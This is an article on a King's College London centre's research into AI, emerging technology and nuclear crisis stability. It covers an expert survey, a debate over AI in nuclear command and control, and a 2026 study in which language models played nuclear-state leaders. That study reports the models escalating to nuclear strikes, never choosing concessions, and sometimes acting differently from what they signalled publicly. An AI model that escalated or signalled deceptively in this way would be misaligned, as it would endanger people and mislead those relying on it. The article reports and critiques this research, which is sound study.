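# The Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London and its work on AI and emerging technology

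## What the centre is and how it came to study new technology

The Centre for Science and Security Studies (CSSS) is a research and teaching group in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. It studies why states and other groups seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and how treaties, inspections, security measures and trade rules can stop them. The centre draws on both War Studies and the Defence Studies Department, which together make up the university's School of Security Studies. Its staff in about 2018 ranged from a physicist and a biochemist to a historian of the Cold War, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London*. The centre came late to artificial intelligence, which it took up as one of several new technologies that might upset relations between nuclear-armed states.

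The centre was founded in 2003 with support from an American philanthropy, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *King's College London, Department of War Studies*. The foundation's *Science, Technology and Security Initiative*, which began the same year, aimed to spend about $50 million over five to seven years to rebuild the supply of scientists who could give governments independent advice on security. The centre suited that aim well because it brought physicists and political scientists together.

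Wyn Bowen, a former United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq, directed the centre from 2007 to 2014, according to King's College London's *Professor Wyn Bowen*. By about 2018 the co-directors were Christopher Hobbs, a physicist, and Matthew Moran, who studies why states seek or give up such weapons. Under these three, the centre worked mainly on practical nuclear security. King's College London (2022) describes surveys, interviews and realistic simulations with practitioners in more than 20 countries, on topics such as smuggled nuclear material and the human failings behind most thefts and sabotage.

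King's College London divides the centre's research into five strands:

- nuclear security, which concerns terrorism and other threats from non-state groups;
- arms control, strategic stability and deterrence;
- non-proliferation and disarmament;
- strategic trade and proliferation finance, meaning the illicit trade in weapons parts and the money behind it (a team called Project Alpha worked on this);
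- open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information.

Emerging technology has no strand of its own. King's places it, along with social media, under arms control, strategic stability and deterrence.

The MacArthur Foundation lists 16 grants to the department between 1986 and 2020, worth $9.68 million in total. In 2020 it gave $300,000 for work on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament. According to the foundation's *King's College London, Centre for Science and Security Studies*, the grant was mainly for studying how the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons outright might affect the NPT. It also aimed, among other things, to reduce the risks of emerging technology.

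Most of the money specifically for technology came from another American foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It gave $100,000 for a project on arms control that ran from August 2018 to December 2020, and jointly funded a $175,000 project on Twitter with the US Department of Defense. Together, the two budgets were smaller than MacArthur's NPT grant, which helps explain why the centre's technology studies nearly always start from a nuclear question.

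### The vocabulary of the field

"Emerging technology" here means technology that is not yet widely used, or whose effects on security are not yet clear. The centre has applied the term to technologies including AI, cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and blockchain. A few older ideas from nuclear strategy help explain why these technologies are worrying or useful.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Heather Williams, a lecturer at the centre who wrote or co-wrote most of its technology studies, describes one way it can fail in *Remaining relevant* (2020), using a scenario from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Some satellites carry both nuclear and conventional command links, and a country might attack one only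 to hamper its enemy's conventional forces. The enemy, unable to know this, would see its nuclear communications failing, as they would at the start of a nuclear attack. If it believes it has only minutes to respond, it may launch.

King's College London's *Arms Control* divides strategic stability into crisis stability, in which nuclear states have little incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, in which they have little incentive to race for new weapons. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre around missile defences, threaten arms race stability. Russia deployed one, the Avangard, in 2019, and Williams judged in 2020 that a race between the major powers had already begun.

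Crisis stability exists when, during a confrontation, neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first. If one state fears that a rival could destroy its whole arsenal in a surprise attack, every false alarm gives it a reason to fire while it still can. This is true even if the rival has no such plan, so technologies that only confuse people can weaken crisis stability, as faster missiles can.

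Governments also disagree about what stability includes. According to the outline of Williams's University of Oxford seminar, *From ICBMs to Instagram*, the United States and other Western countries have usually considered only nuclear forces, while Russia and China include all offensive and defensive forces as well as information operations.

A technology is dual use if it has both peaceful and harmful applications. Williams gives the example of 3D printing, which is used in ordinary manufacturing but could also produce items that the NPT restricts. Export controls are licensing rules on goods, software and know-how that could help build weapons. A British firm, for instance, needs a licence to export certain high-precision machine tools because they can also shape parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

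### The technology programme of 2019 to 2021

The centre's series of technology studies began with a problem in arms control. Cold War treaties mostly limited the same kinds of weapons on both sides. That approach fails when one state leads in hypersonic weapons and its rival leads in something else. In a journal article, *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019), Williams proposed "asymmetric arms control", in which states would trade limits on different kinds of weapons. Russia, for example, might cap its glide vehicles in return for American restraint on missile defence. The Carnegie-funded project planned a workshop where nuclear, conventional, cyber and space specialists would look for such trades, according to King's College London's *Arms Control and Emerging Technology*.

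The scheme would let two sides reach a deal without first owning the same things. But governments that define stability differently will struggle to agree how many interceptors are equivalent to one glider, and software is far harder to count than either. King's also made the scheme conditional on Washington and Moscow recommitting to cooperation, and acknowledged that a "post-arms control era" might be near.

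*Remaining relevant*, published in August 2020, was about the NPT rather than bilateral deals. Williams argued that the treaty would become irrelevant if its members kept ignoring emerging technology, and she gave three reasons for this neglect. Members had been preoccupied with the ban treaty, collapsing arms control agreements, and the cases of Iran and North Korea. Many were also reluctant to discuss non-nuclear weapons in a nuclear forum, as quarrels over Syria's chemical weapons had shown in 2017 and 2018. The third reason was that the treaty's processes are slow.

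Williams argued that the NPT is still worth using because it is a forum as well as a set of obligations, where states with and without nuclear weapons regularly meet. She wanted the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to discuss specific dangers, such as cyber threats to command satellites, and report back to the other members. She suggested that states without nuclear weapons could set up a commission of officials and outside experts.

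In the paper's discussion of AI, Williams cites a warning from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that machine learning could speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. She answers that the same techniques, used to find patterns in large amounts of intelligence data, could show leaders more clearly what an adversary is doing and so give them more time. Both claims rest on scenarios, which Williams offers as illustrations. She says the effect depends on the application, which is sensible but gives a diplomat no way to tell which effect will be larger.

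The Twitter project collected the most data. Williams and her colleague Alexi Drew asked whether social media could push states towards war, and published the results in July 2020 as *Escalation by Tweet*. According to King's College London's *Twitter Escalation*, the work combined an analysis of crises from 2018 to 2020 with two simulations. Three groups of master's students played through a crisis in the first simulation, in May 2019, with help from expert facilitators. A follow-up simulation took place a year later.

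In a newspaper article from the same month, *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*, Williams (2020) distinguishes three routes to escalation. A leader writing for voters at home may accidentally alarm a foreign government. A government may spread disinformation to provoke a rival. Or a third party, such as a group of hackers, may trigger the escalation.

Williams and Drew's main case is the confrontation between the United States and Iran in January 2020. Over ten days President Trump tweeted more than 181 times, 69 of them about Iran, while Iran's foreign minister tweeted about the crisis 12 times. On January 3 the US secretary of state sent 23 tweets about allies and a peaceful outcome. The next day Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD AND VERY FAST". Williams and Drew concluded that the United States was unusually exposed to disinformation, partly because about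 20 percent of Americans used Twitter, compared with 6 percent of Russians. They advised leaders to stop tweeting once a crisis starts and rely on coordinated official statements instead.

The advice is easy to follow and probably sound, but the evidence for the danger is weaker. Counting a government's tweets doesn't show how its adversary read them, and the share of citizens on a platform is weak evidence about the few people who decide on war. Williams returned to the question in a later book with Freedman, which examined four information campaigns, including the Iran crisis, and asked whether social media had so far been a "game changer" in strategy at all.

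In his October 2020 report *The Trust Machine*, Lyndon Burford, a research associate at the centre, proposed using blockchain to check that a state has really dismantled its warheads. A blockchain is an encrypted record that several parties keep jointly, with no central authority, and that none of them can secretly alter. Inspectors need such a record because dismantlement produces a lot of sensitive data that rivals must trust but may not freely read. King's College London's *New report argues blockchain could help reduce nuclear risks* (2020) lists several uses for the record. It could log each warhead's chain of custody, let states without nuclear weapons confirm that the data were intact without seeing them, and let a government lodge a secret declaration and unlock it in stages as relations improved. The weak point is data entry, because a blockchain would also preserve any false reading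 entered into it, so inspectors and sensors still have to get the facts right.

None of these four studies is mainly about AI. AI became more prominent in the programme in 2021, when Jessica Cox and Williams published an article on AI and nuclear stability, and Marina Favaro, then a consultant at King's, published an expert survey of technologies that could worsen a nuclear crisis. In May of that year, Favaro and Williams (2021) summed up the programme in *Written evidence submitted by Marina Favaro and Heather Williams*, for a parliamentary inquiry into technology and British foreign policy. They warned against treating emerging technologies as one broad category of risk. They said AI might cause misunderstanding if used in nuclear command, but might contribute to security if used in early warning or in checking compliance with treaties.

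### Where the authors went

The group soon dispersed. Williams became director of the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which announced the appointment in May 2022 (CSIS, 2022). Drew became a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to Elrha's *Alexi Drew*. Burford now leads a project on the transparency of nuclear arsenals at BASIC, a London think tank.

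Favaro went to work at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, in January 2023, according to The Org's directory entry *Marina Favaro*. By November 2024 she was its national security policy lead. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes her in that role on a pilot in which the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a Claude model for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The same agency had earlier provided $243,000 for the centre's work on disarmament and deterrence, according to King's College London's *Disarmament and Deterrence*.

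### The change of 2025

In 2025 King's launched the Centre for Nuclear Strategy and Security (CNSS), another nuclear centre in the same department. CNSS focuses on nuclear weapons and aims to train scholars and practitioners, advise decision-makers and build up research across disciplines. King's marked the launch with a panel on strategic stability in Europe and the North Atlantic. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a professor of war studies, chaired the panel, and the speakers included three former US officials now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

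It is unclear whether CNSS has replaced CSSS. The web address that once introduced CSSS now shows King's College London's description of CNSS, and Bowen's current staff profile lists CNSS among the university's research centres but omits CSSS. Both suggest that it has. However, other CSSS pages remain online, including the one that sets out the five strands. That page carried news of a reference guide for the year's NPT review as late as April 2026, but this is weak evidence that CSSS is still active, because the same feed includes a project on health disinformation in the Canadian Arctic. In late 2025, King's College London's *Policy Engagement* still advertised a CSSS master's degree in science and international security.

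The description of CNSS mentions no predecessor. It refers only to the department's "unique legacy of strategic nuclear thought", which would fit a successor to CSSS or a separate centre alongside it equally well. By contrast, the Centre for Statecraft and National Security (CSNS), a different new centre at King's with a similar abbreviation, names the two older centres that merged to form it in 2025.

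The two differ more clearly on AI. King's College London lists the research interests of CNSS as proliferation, competition among nuclear powers, the security and safety of arsenals, and the changing role of nuclear weapons in conflict. The list includes neither AI nor emerging technology. Research on AI and nuclear crises continues elsewhere in the university, notably in Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulations, but CSSS did not produce those.

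## The 2021 survey of which technologies could worsen a nuclear crisis

In her survey, Favaro tried to break up the "broad category of risk" that she and Williams had warned Parliament about. She asked which technologies were most likely, within ten years, to push a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear state past the nuclear threshold, meaning the first use of a nuclear weapon (*Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro 2021). She did not ask what might start such a crisis.

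### How the experts scored the technologies

Favaro started with 21 technologies from a smaller trial in 2020 and cut them to ten. She used Acton's list of four kinds of non-nuclear technology that endanger crisis stability: precise conventional weapons, means of attacking NC3, missile interceptors and information-gathering systems. She added a fifth kind based on the American analyst Rebecca Hersman's idea of "wormhole escalation", in which a crisis jumps suddenly from minor clashes to the nuclear level.

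The scoring followed a procedure called STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology), which the American research organisation RAND developed for transport planning. Experts score each technology on its likely impact and on the barriers to adopting it. In this survey, they scored the impact on crisis stability and the barriers to adoption by the UK.

In January and February 2021, 61 experts completed the survey, 58 percent of them from policy and 42 percent from science and technology. They answered 14 questions on each technology. Eight were about impact: whether the technology could enable a disarming first strike (with three follow-up questions), whether it would strengthen or erode nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), how it would affect decision time and awareness, how far it could spread false information, and whether defences against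 it exist. The other six were about feasibility: how advanced the technology was in the UK, and how far money, staffing, regulation, law and ethics, or technical problems might hold it back.

Favaro told the experts to score only technologies they knew well. On average they scored 3.8 of the ten, which works out at about 23 experts per technology. A different but overlapping group therefore scored each technology, and few experts compared all ten.

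### Why the survey used clusters

Favaro first converted the answers to a common scale, on which 5 always meant high impact or high feasibility, and averaged them. But technologies can have the same average for different reasons. In an invented example, technology A scores 5 for enabling a first strike and 1 for spreading false information, while technology B scores 1 and 5. Both average 3, so a ranking would treat them as equal, even though a treaty limiting missiles might address A but would do nothing about B.

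Clustering keeps the scores separate by treating each technology as a point. A sits at (5, 1) and B at (1, 5), as far apart as the scale allows. A third technology at (4, 1) would be grouped with A, even though A and B both average 3 and the third averages 2.5.

Favaro grouped the technologies using k-means, a common algorithm that can compare answers to many questions at once. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and Favaro settled on four. The algorithm places k centres among the points representing the technologies, assigns each technology to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A discussion with seven of the respondents then helped Favaro work out what the technologies in each group had in common.

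| Cluster | Technology | Average impact (out of 5) | Average feasibility for the UK (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort: higher impact, higher feasibility | Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| | Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| Compress: higher impact, lower feasibility | Missiles that destroy satellites | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| | Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| | AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 |
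| | Satellites that can approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 |
| | Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Thwart: lower impact, lower feasibility | Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Illuminate: lower impact, higher feasibility | AI for surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| | Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 |

Some technologies distort the information leaders rely on, and others compress the time they have to decide. Directed energy weapons might thwart a nuclear attack by shooting down missiles, but this ability can weaken crisis stability by making a rival doubt that it could retaliate. Other technologies illuminate the situation, giving leaders a fuller picture, though an enemy who tampered with them could mislead those leaders.

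Hypersonic missiles and deepfakes are similar to the invented example. Their average impact is almost identical, but the experts thought hypersonic missiles were the most likely of the ten technologies to enable a disarming first strike, whereas deepfakes cause harm through deception.

AI appears in three of the four clusters, as deepfakes, cyber operations and surveillance, and robot swarms also depend on it. The experts were worried about deepfakes and generally hopeful about surveillance, so the survey doesn't support a single verdict on AI. They judged how each technology might affect nuclear command, including AI for surveillance, which could supply commanders with data. But the list didn't include AI inside NC3, such as systems that advise on a launch or carry one out.

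### From false information to escalation

Deepfakes are realistic fake video or audio made with machine learning. Favaro describes how one could get into a state's classified intelligence. Officials who discovered it might suspect all their other sources, and leaders who no longer trusted their information about the enemy might strike "blindly, and potentially first". Deepfakes on social media could add to the danger, since leaders face pressure to respond before anyone has checked the facts.

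Interference with the satellites that detect missile launches and carry orders could also worsen a crisis. Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Either could lead to a mistaken launch like the one in Acton's scenario, in which a state interprets satellite failures as the start of a nuclear attack.

The satellite route is the more convincing of the two, because distrust of intelligence could just as well make leaders wait. A forgery that leaders believe is probably more dangerous than one that makes them doubt everything. Doubt was the safe response in 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and prevented a possible counterattack, as QOSHE's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) recounts.

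### How well the ranking holds up

Favaro concluded that the distorting technologies were the most worrying. That conclusion depends more on feasibility than on impact. Five technologies have average impact scores between 3.69 and 3.84, and missiles that destroy satellites have the highest. With about 23 experts per technology, differences this small mean little. Deepfakes and satellite jamming stand out because the experts also thought they would be easier to adopt.

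The experts judged feasibility only for the UK. Favaro acknowledges this and uses the UK as a proxy, reasoning that whatever is feasible for Britain is also feasible for NATO. But a technology that isn't feasible for Britain may still be feasible elsewhere. The experts put hypersonic missiles at an early stage of development in the UK, although the United States, China and Russia already had them. They rated AI-powered cyber operations less feasible partly because of legal limits, which an adversary might ignore. A British leader in a crisis would have to worry about what the other side has. Favaro and Williams were less clear about the UK-only scope in their evidence to Parliament, which described the scores as covering "the UK and other international actors".

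Favaro also warns that experts are prone to hype, and some of her respondents said experts had hyped hypersonic missiles. The survey's design may have made this worse, because respondents chose which technologies to score, so enthusiasts could rate their own subject highly without having to compare it with the rest. Favaro found her respondents through existing professional networks, which may have narrowed the range of opinion.

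STREAM is also limited because it scores technologies one at a time, while Favaro expected the most disruptive effects to come from combinations. False data would be far more dangerous, for example, if a fast missile left leaders only minutes to check it. The method also gives little indication of how an adversary would respond to a new technology, or of future countermeasures.

To check the clusters, Favaro tested whether technologies in different clusters had significantly different scores, and they always did. This is weaker support than it seems, because the algorithm had already grouped the technologies by differences in their scores.

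A second survey, carried out in the autumn of 2021, is a better test. Favaro and two colleagues at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute asked 30 experts about twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) reports that AI for information warfare, which includes deepfakes, was again among the worst for crisis stability, while AI for command and surveillance was again among the most helpful. But directed energy weapons, which formed their own low-impact cluster in the first survey, were now in the most worrying group, with information warfare, anti-satellite weapons and hypersonic missiles.

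Some of that change arose because the Hamburg survey also covered arms races and humanitarian principles. But directed energy weapons ranked among the four worst even on crisis stability alone. The warning about deepfakes has therefore held up better than the four clusters. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, so neither survey shows how Russian or Chinese specialists see these risks.

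### Deepfake law and early-warning satellites

Favaro recommended that the UK start by banning deepfake pornography made without the subject's consent, then build on that ban to outlaw other harmful uses of a person's "digital replica". She cited a count in which such pornography made up 96 percent of deepfake videos online in 2019. It is also a security risk, because a forger could use it to blackmail officials with access to secrets.

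Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, under the government's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). A further law followed on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It criminalises "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images, and gives online platforms 48 hours from being notified to remove intimate images shared without consent.

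The wider ban has not followed. The UK has no specific right protecting a person's digital likeness, according to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026), though a House of Lords committee called for new protections in March 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a government report that month acknowledged that existing copyright and performers' rights were inadequate, and the government said it would explore a "personality right". SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) notes that the government planned a consultation on digital replicas for the summer.

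The new offences are justified because they protect victims of sexual abuse, but they do little about nuclear risk. They don't cover a fake speech by a president or a forged military order, and British criminal law would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. Favaro's advice on detection is more relevant to a crisis. She wanted better data for training detection tools and supported an industry coalition, founded by Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others, that sets standards for recording where a video or image came from.

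Her proposals on satellites addressed the nuclear problem more directly. She wanted manufacturers to design satellites with protection built in, and governments to spread important functions across more satellites and orbits, though she admitted this would also give attackers more targets. She urged the UK to use United Nations talks on responsible behaviour in space to protect satellites linked to early warning. She also wanted each of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to promise not to target the others' NC3.

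She also thought Britain needed its own system for tracking objects in orbit. Favaro and Williams made the same case to Parliament and suggested that two radars, one in the Falklands and one in northern Scotland, might be enough. They wanted a civilian programme because it is easier to share civilian data with the armed forces than to share military data with civilians.

Analysts were still arguing for restraint in space four years later. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, suggested that European states raise the issue with China. They argued that an attack on early-warning or command satellites could lead to a disastrous miscalculation, and that the debris would make space less usable for everyone. They thought the shared interest in avoiding this could be a basis for dialogue, which is much less than the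 pledges Favaro wanted.

### The forecast to 2030, seen from 2026

More than half of the ten years have passed, and the prediction about deepfakes looks accurate so far. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* describes India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals, watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths" during their conflict in May 2025. It also describes an attempt to extract information from officials by imitating the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argued that Russian disinformation, including deepfakes, risked a war with NATO in October 2022.

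Nobody used a nuclear weapon in either crisis, and the presence of fakes doesn't show that they changed leaders' decisions. The detailed accounts of how AI disinformation could lead to nuclear use are still hypothetical, including Lin's three scenarios in the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Favaro was right that the technology would spread quickly, but her claim about its effect on a nuclear crisis remains largely untested.

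The feasibility score for AI-powered cyber operations now looks too low. Favaro expected machines to search for weaknesses in software and write malicious code in the "medium term", and AI systems now do both. The Hamburg experts anticipated this in late 2021, when they placed AI for cyber operations among the three high-impact technologies closest to deployment.

Errors of this kind are common in technology forecasting. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of 1990s forecasts for 2020, which found that the forecasts were fairly accurate overall but less accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Most of the AI items on the 2021 list gather and process information, so their scores are most in need of a fresh survey.

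## Whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control

The 2021 survey left out AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jessica Cox, then NATO's director of nuclear policy, and Heather Williams had addressed that subject two months earlier in a journal article, *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), which contains the centre's main argument about AI and nuclear weapons. They thought AI could make nuclear crises safer, provided that people still took the decisions, whereas most scholars expected emerging technology to make crises more dangerous.

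### How AI might strengthen stability

A government that seems to be under attack must work out whether missiles are coming, then choose a response before they land. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) outline the argument, which they associate with Cox and Williams, that effective AI could detect attacks sooner and more accurately, giving leaders more time to consider a response. As a hypothetical example, if missiles take 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the attack, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the attack in 3 minutes would give the leader 22. The leader could use the extra time to call the rival government or wait for data from another sensor.

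AI could also help verify arms control treaties. Software can search far more satellite images than analysts can, and governments may accept limits more readily if they expect to catch cheating. This is the safer of the two uses, because analysts have weeks to check a suspicious image and a mistake would probably cause only a diplomatic quarrel. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) repeats both arguments.

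Cox and Williams made their argument on the firm condition that states cannot outsource nuclear decisions. The argument also depends on the warning software being reliable, which is hard to establish because no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another. Developers therefore have no real examples for training or testing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI could draw false conclusions that look accurate, including a warning of an attack that isn't happening.

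### Why Johnson expects the opposite

James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, had argued in the same journal a year earlier that AI could make nuclear crises less stable. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he gives two main reasons: AI could shorten the time available for decisions, and nobody may be able to follow its reasoning. Both would interfere with signalling, in which a government moves forces or issues warnings to show resolve without attacking. Signalling works only if the rival interprets the signal correctly. If software mistakes a show of force for preparation for a strike, officials may have neither the time nor the information to find the error.

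Johnson blames films such as *The Terminator* for misconceptions about what military AI can do (*In the AI age, the world must work together*, 2021). He disagrees with Cox and Williams about how states would use ordinary software, and especially about whether faster analysis would give leaders more time or less.

Whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control probably depends on whether a state's nuclear forces could survive an attack. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, which could retaliate after an attack, so it gains little by launching quickly and could use better warning from AI software to delay a decision. A state whose missiles are vulnerable on the ground might use the same software to launch sooner. Cox and Williams's argument is therefore strongest for the states that already have the least reason to launch quickly.

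### Keeping a human in the loop

In evidence to Parliament in May 2021, Favaro and Williams urged NATO members to commit, individually and jointly, to keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions. This means a person must take or approve a decision that a machine has informed.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since promised human control in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They are the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle of human control in November 2024 (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026). However, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that national positions on what human control requires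 remain unclear.

Dead Hand, a Soviet system from the Cold War, shows how little the phrase can guarantee. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. A person still made the final decision, but the machine had already determined that an attack had happened, that the leaders were dead and that this official should decide.

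AI could have a similar influence without any power to launch. It could filter the sensor readings that reach an officer, estimate the probability of an attack and list possible responses. The officer could refuse to act, but might not know what the software had left out. Ford calls one version of this problem "functional decisional displacement", in which people keep formal authority while the machine in effect decides. He also thinks decision aids might improve on present practice, and tired officials with incomplete information do make mistakes. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), is more worried that such tools will distort the information people receive and the choices they consider.

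The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983 shows why a human operator needs separate sources to compare. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks (2024), explain that Petrov was suspicious because the satellite system reported so few missiles and ground radar hadn't detected them. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into one high-confidence warning, he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt.

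A pledge about launch decisions also doesn't cover most of the systems that could mislead the person deciding. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many conventional networks and sensors feed information into them. AI in an ordinary intelligence system could therefore affect a nuclear decision even if a government kept AI out of NC3.

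Governments may also be tempted to abandon the pledge because automation could make their nuclear threats more credible, since a leader who has handed over control can't back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against helping. Some versions of the threat involved an automated nuclear launch system. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or effective, though the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament didn't.

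Some analysts want to keep machines away from launch decisions but use language models, AI systems trained on text, for advice. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that the US military should use these models to understand how conflicts might escalate. That makes it important to know how the models handle escalation.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

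In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's, published an experiment in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. King's credits the study to the Defence Studies Department, not to CSSS.

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army.

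On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number from -95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions.

The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

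Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, with deadline | Games reaching "tactical use" or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7% |

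The win–loss figures leave out games that a model played against itself. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic and the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme action worse.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It reached the tactical-use level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and, citing "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

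Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, or 95 percent, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting weapons on alert or announcing that their use is under consideration. The share of games in which at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use was also 95 percent.

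King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first result in its headline and describes it as "threatening nuclear strikes" in its opening sentence. It later quotes Payne giving the second result. Press reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games therefore have a basis in the paper.

Payne's category is slightly too broad because it covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack. Payne notes that a state made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike could be a little below 20.

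The 95 percent figure also counts games, not decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which could be misread as a share of decisions. Payne lists 28 choices at the tactical-use level or above, excluding final turns, which could add at most 42 more. The models made about 650 choices in all, so they chose that level no more than about 11 percent of the time.

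AI Frontiers also defends a *New York Post* headline that called the models more willing to start a nuclear war than "human counterparts". Payne's experiment can't support that comparison because no humans played the game.

### Objections to the study

The rules may have produced much of the escalation. More forceful actions gained territory, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Strategic nuclear threats also had limited effect on territory until one side had used tactical nuclear weapons, which gave the models a reason to use them. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. The models read in one scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against a rival because of its restraint, but in a real crisis restraint may save both countries.

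Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models' behaviour. He points out that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same instructions. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not how much any of them would have escalated under rules that rewarded compromise. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore less informative than the differences between models.

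The deadline result has a similar weakness. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, and two of them threatened the player's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline would separate the two.

Another objection is that the model in the simulations plays a president, while a decision aid would answer officials' questions. Payne agrees that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". He defends the simulations as a way to study crises and to learn how models reason before armed forces rely on them for analysis. AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats, but this is a stronger criticism of the headlines than of Payne's research.

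Payne also acknowledged that 21 games were too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. That has since happened, so the results for each model now mainly show how much models can differ.

### Two follow-up studies

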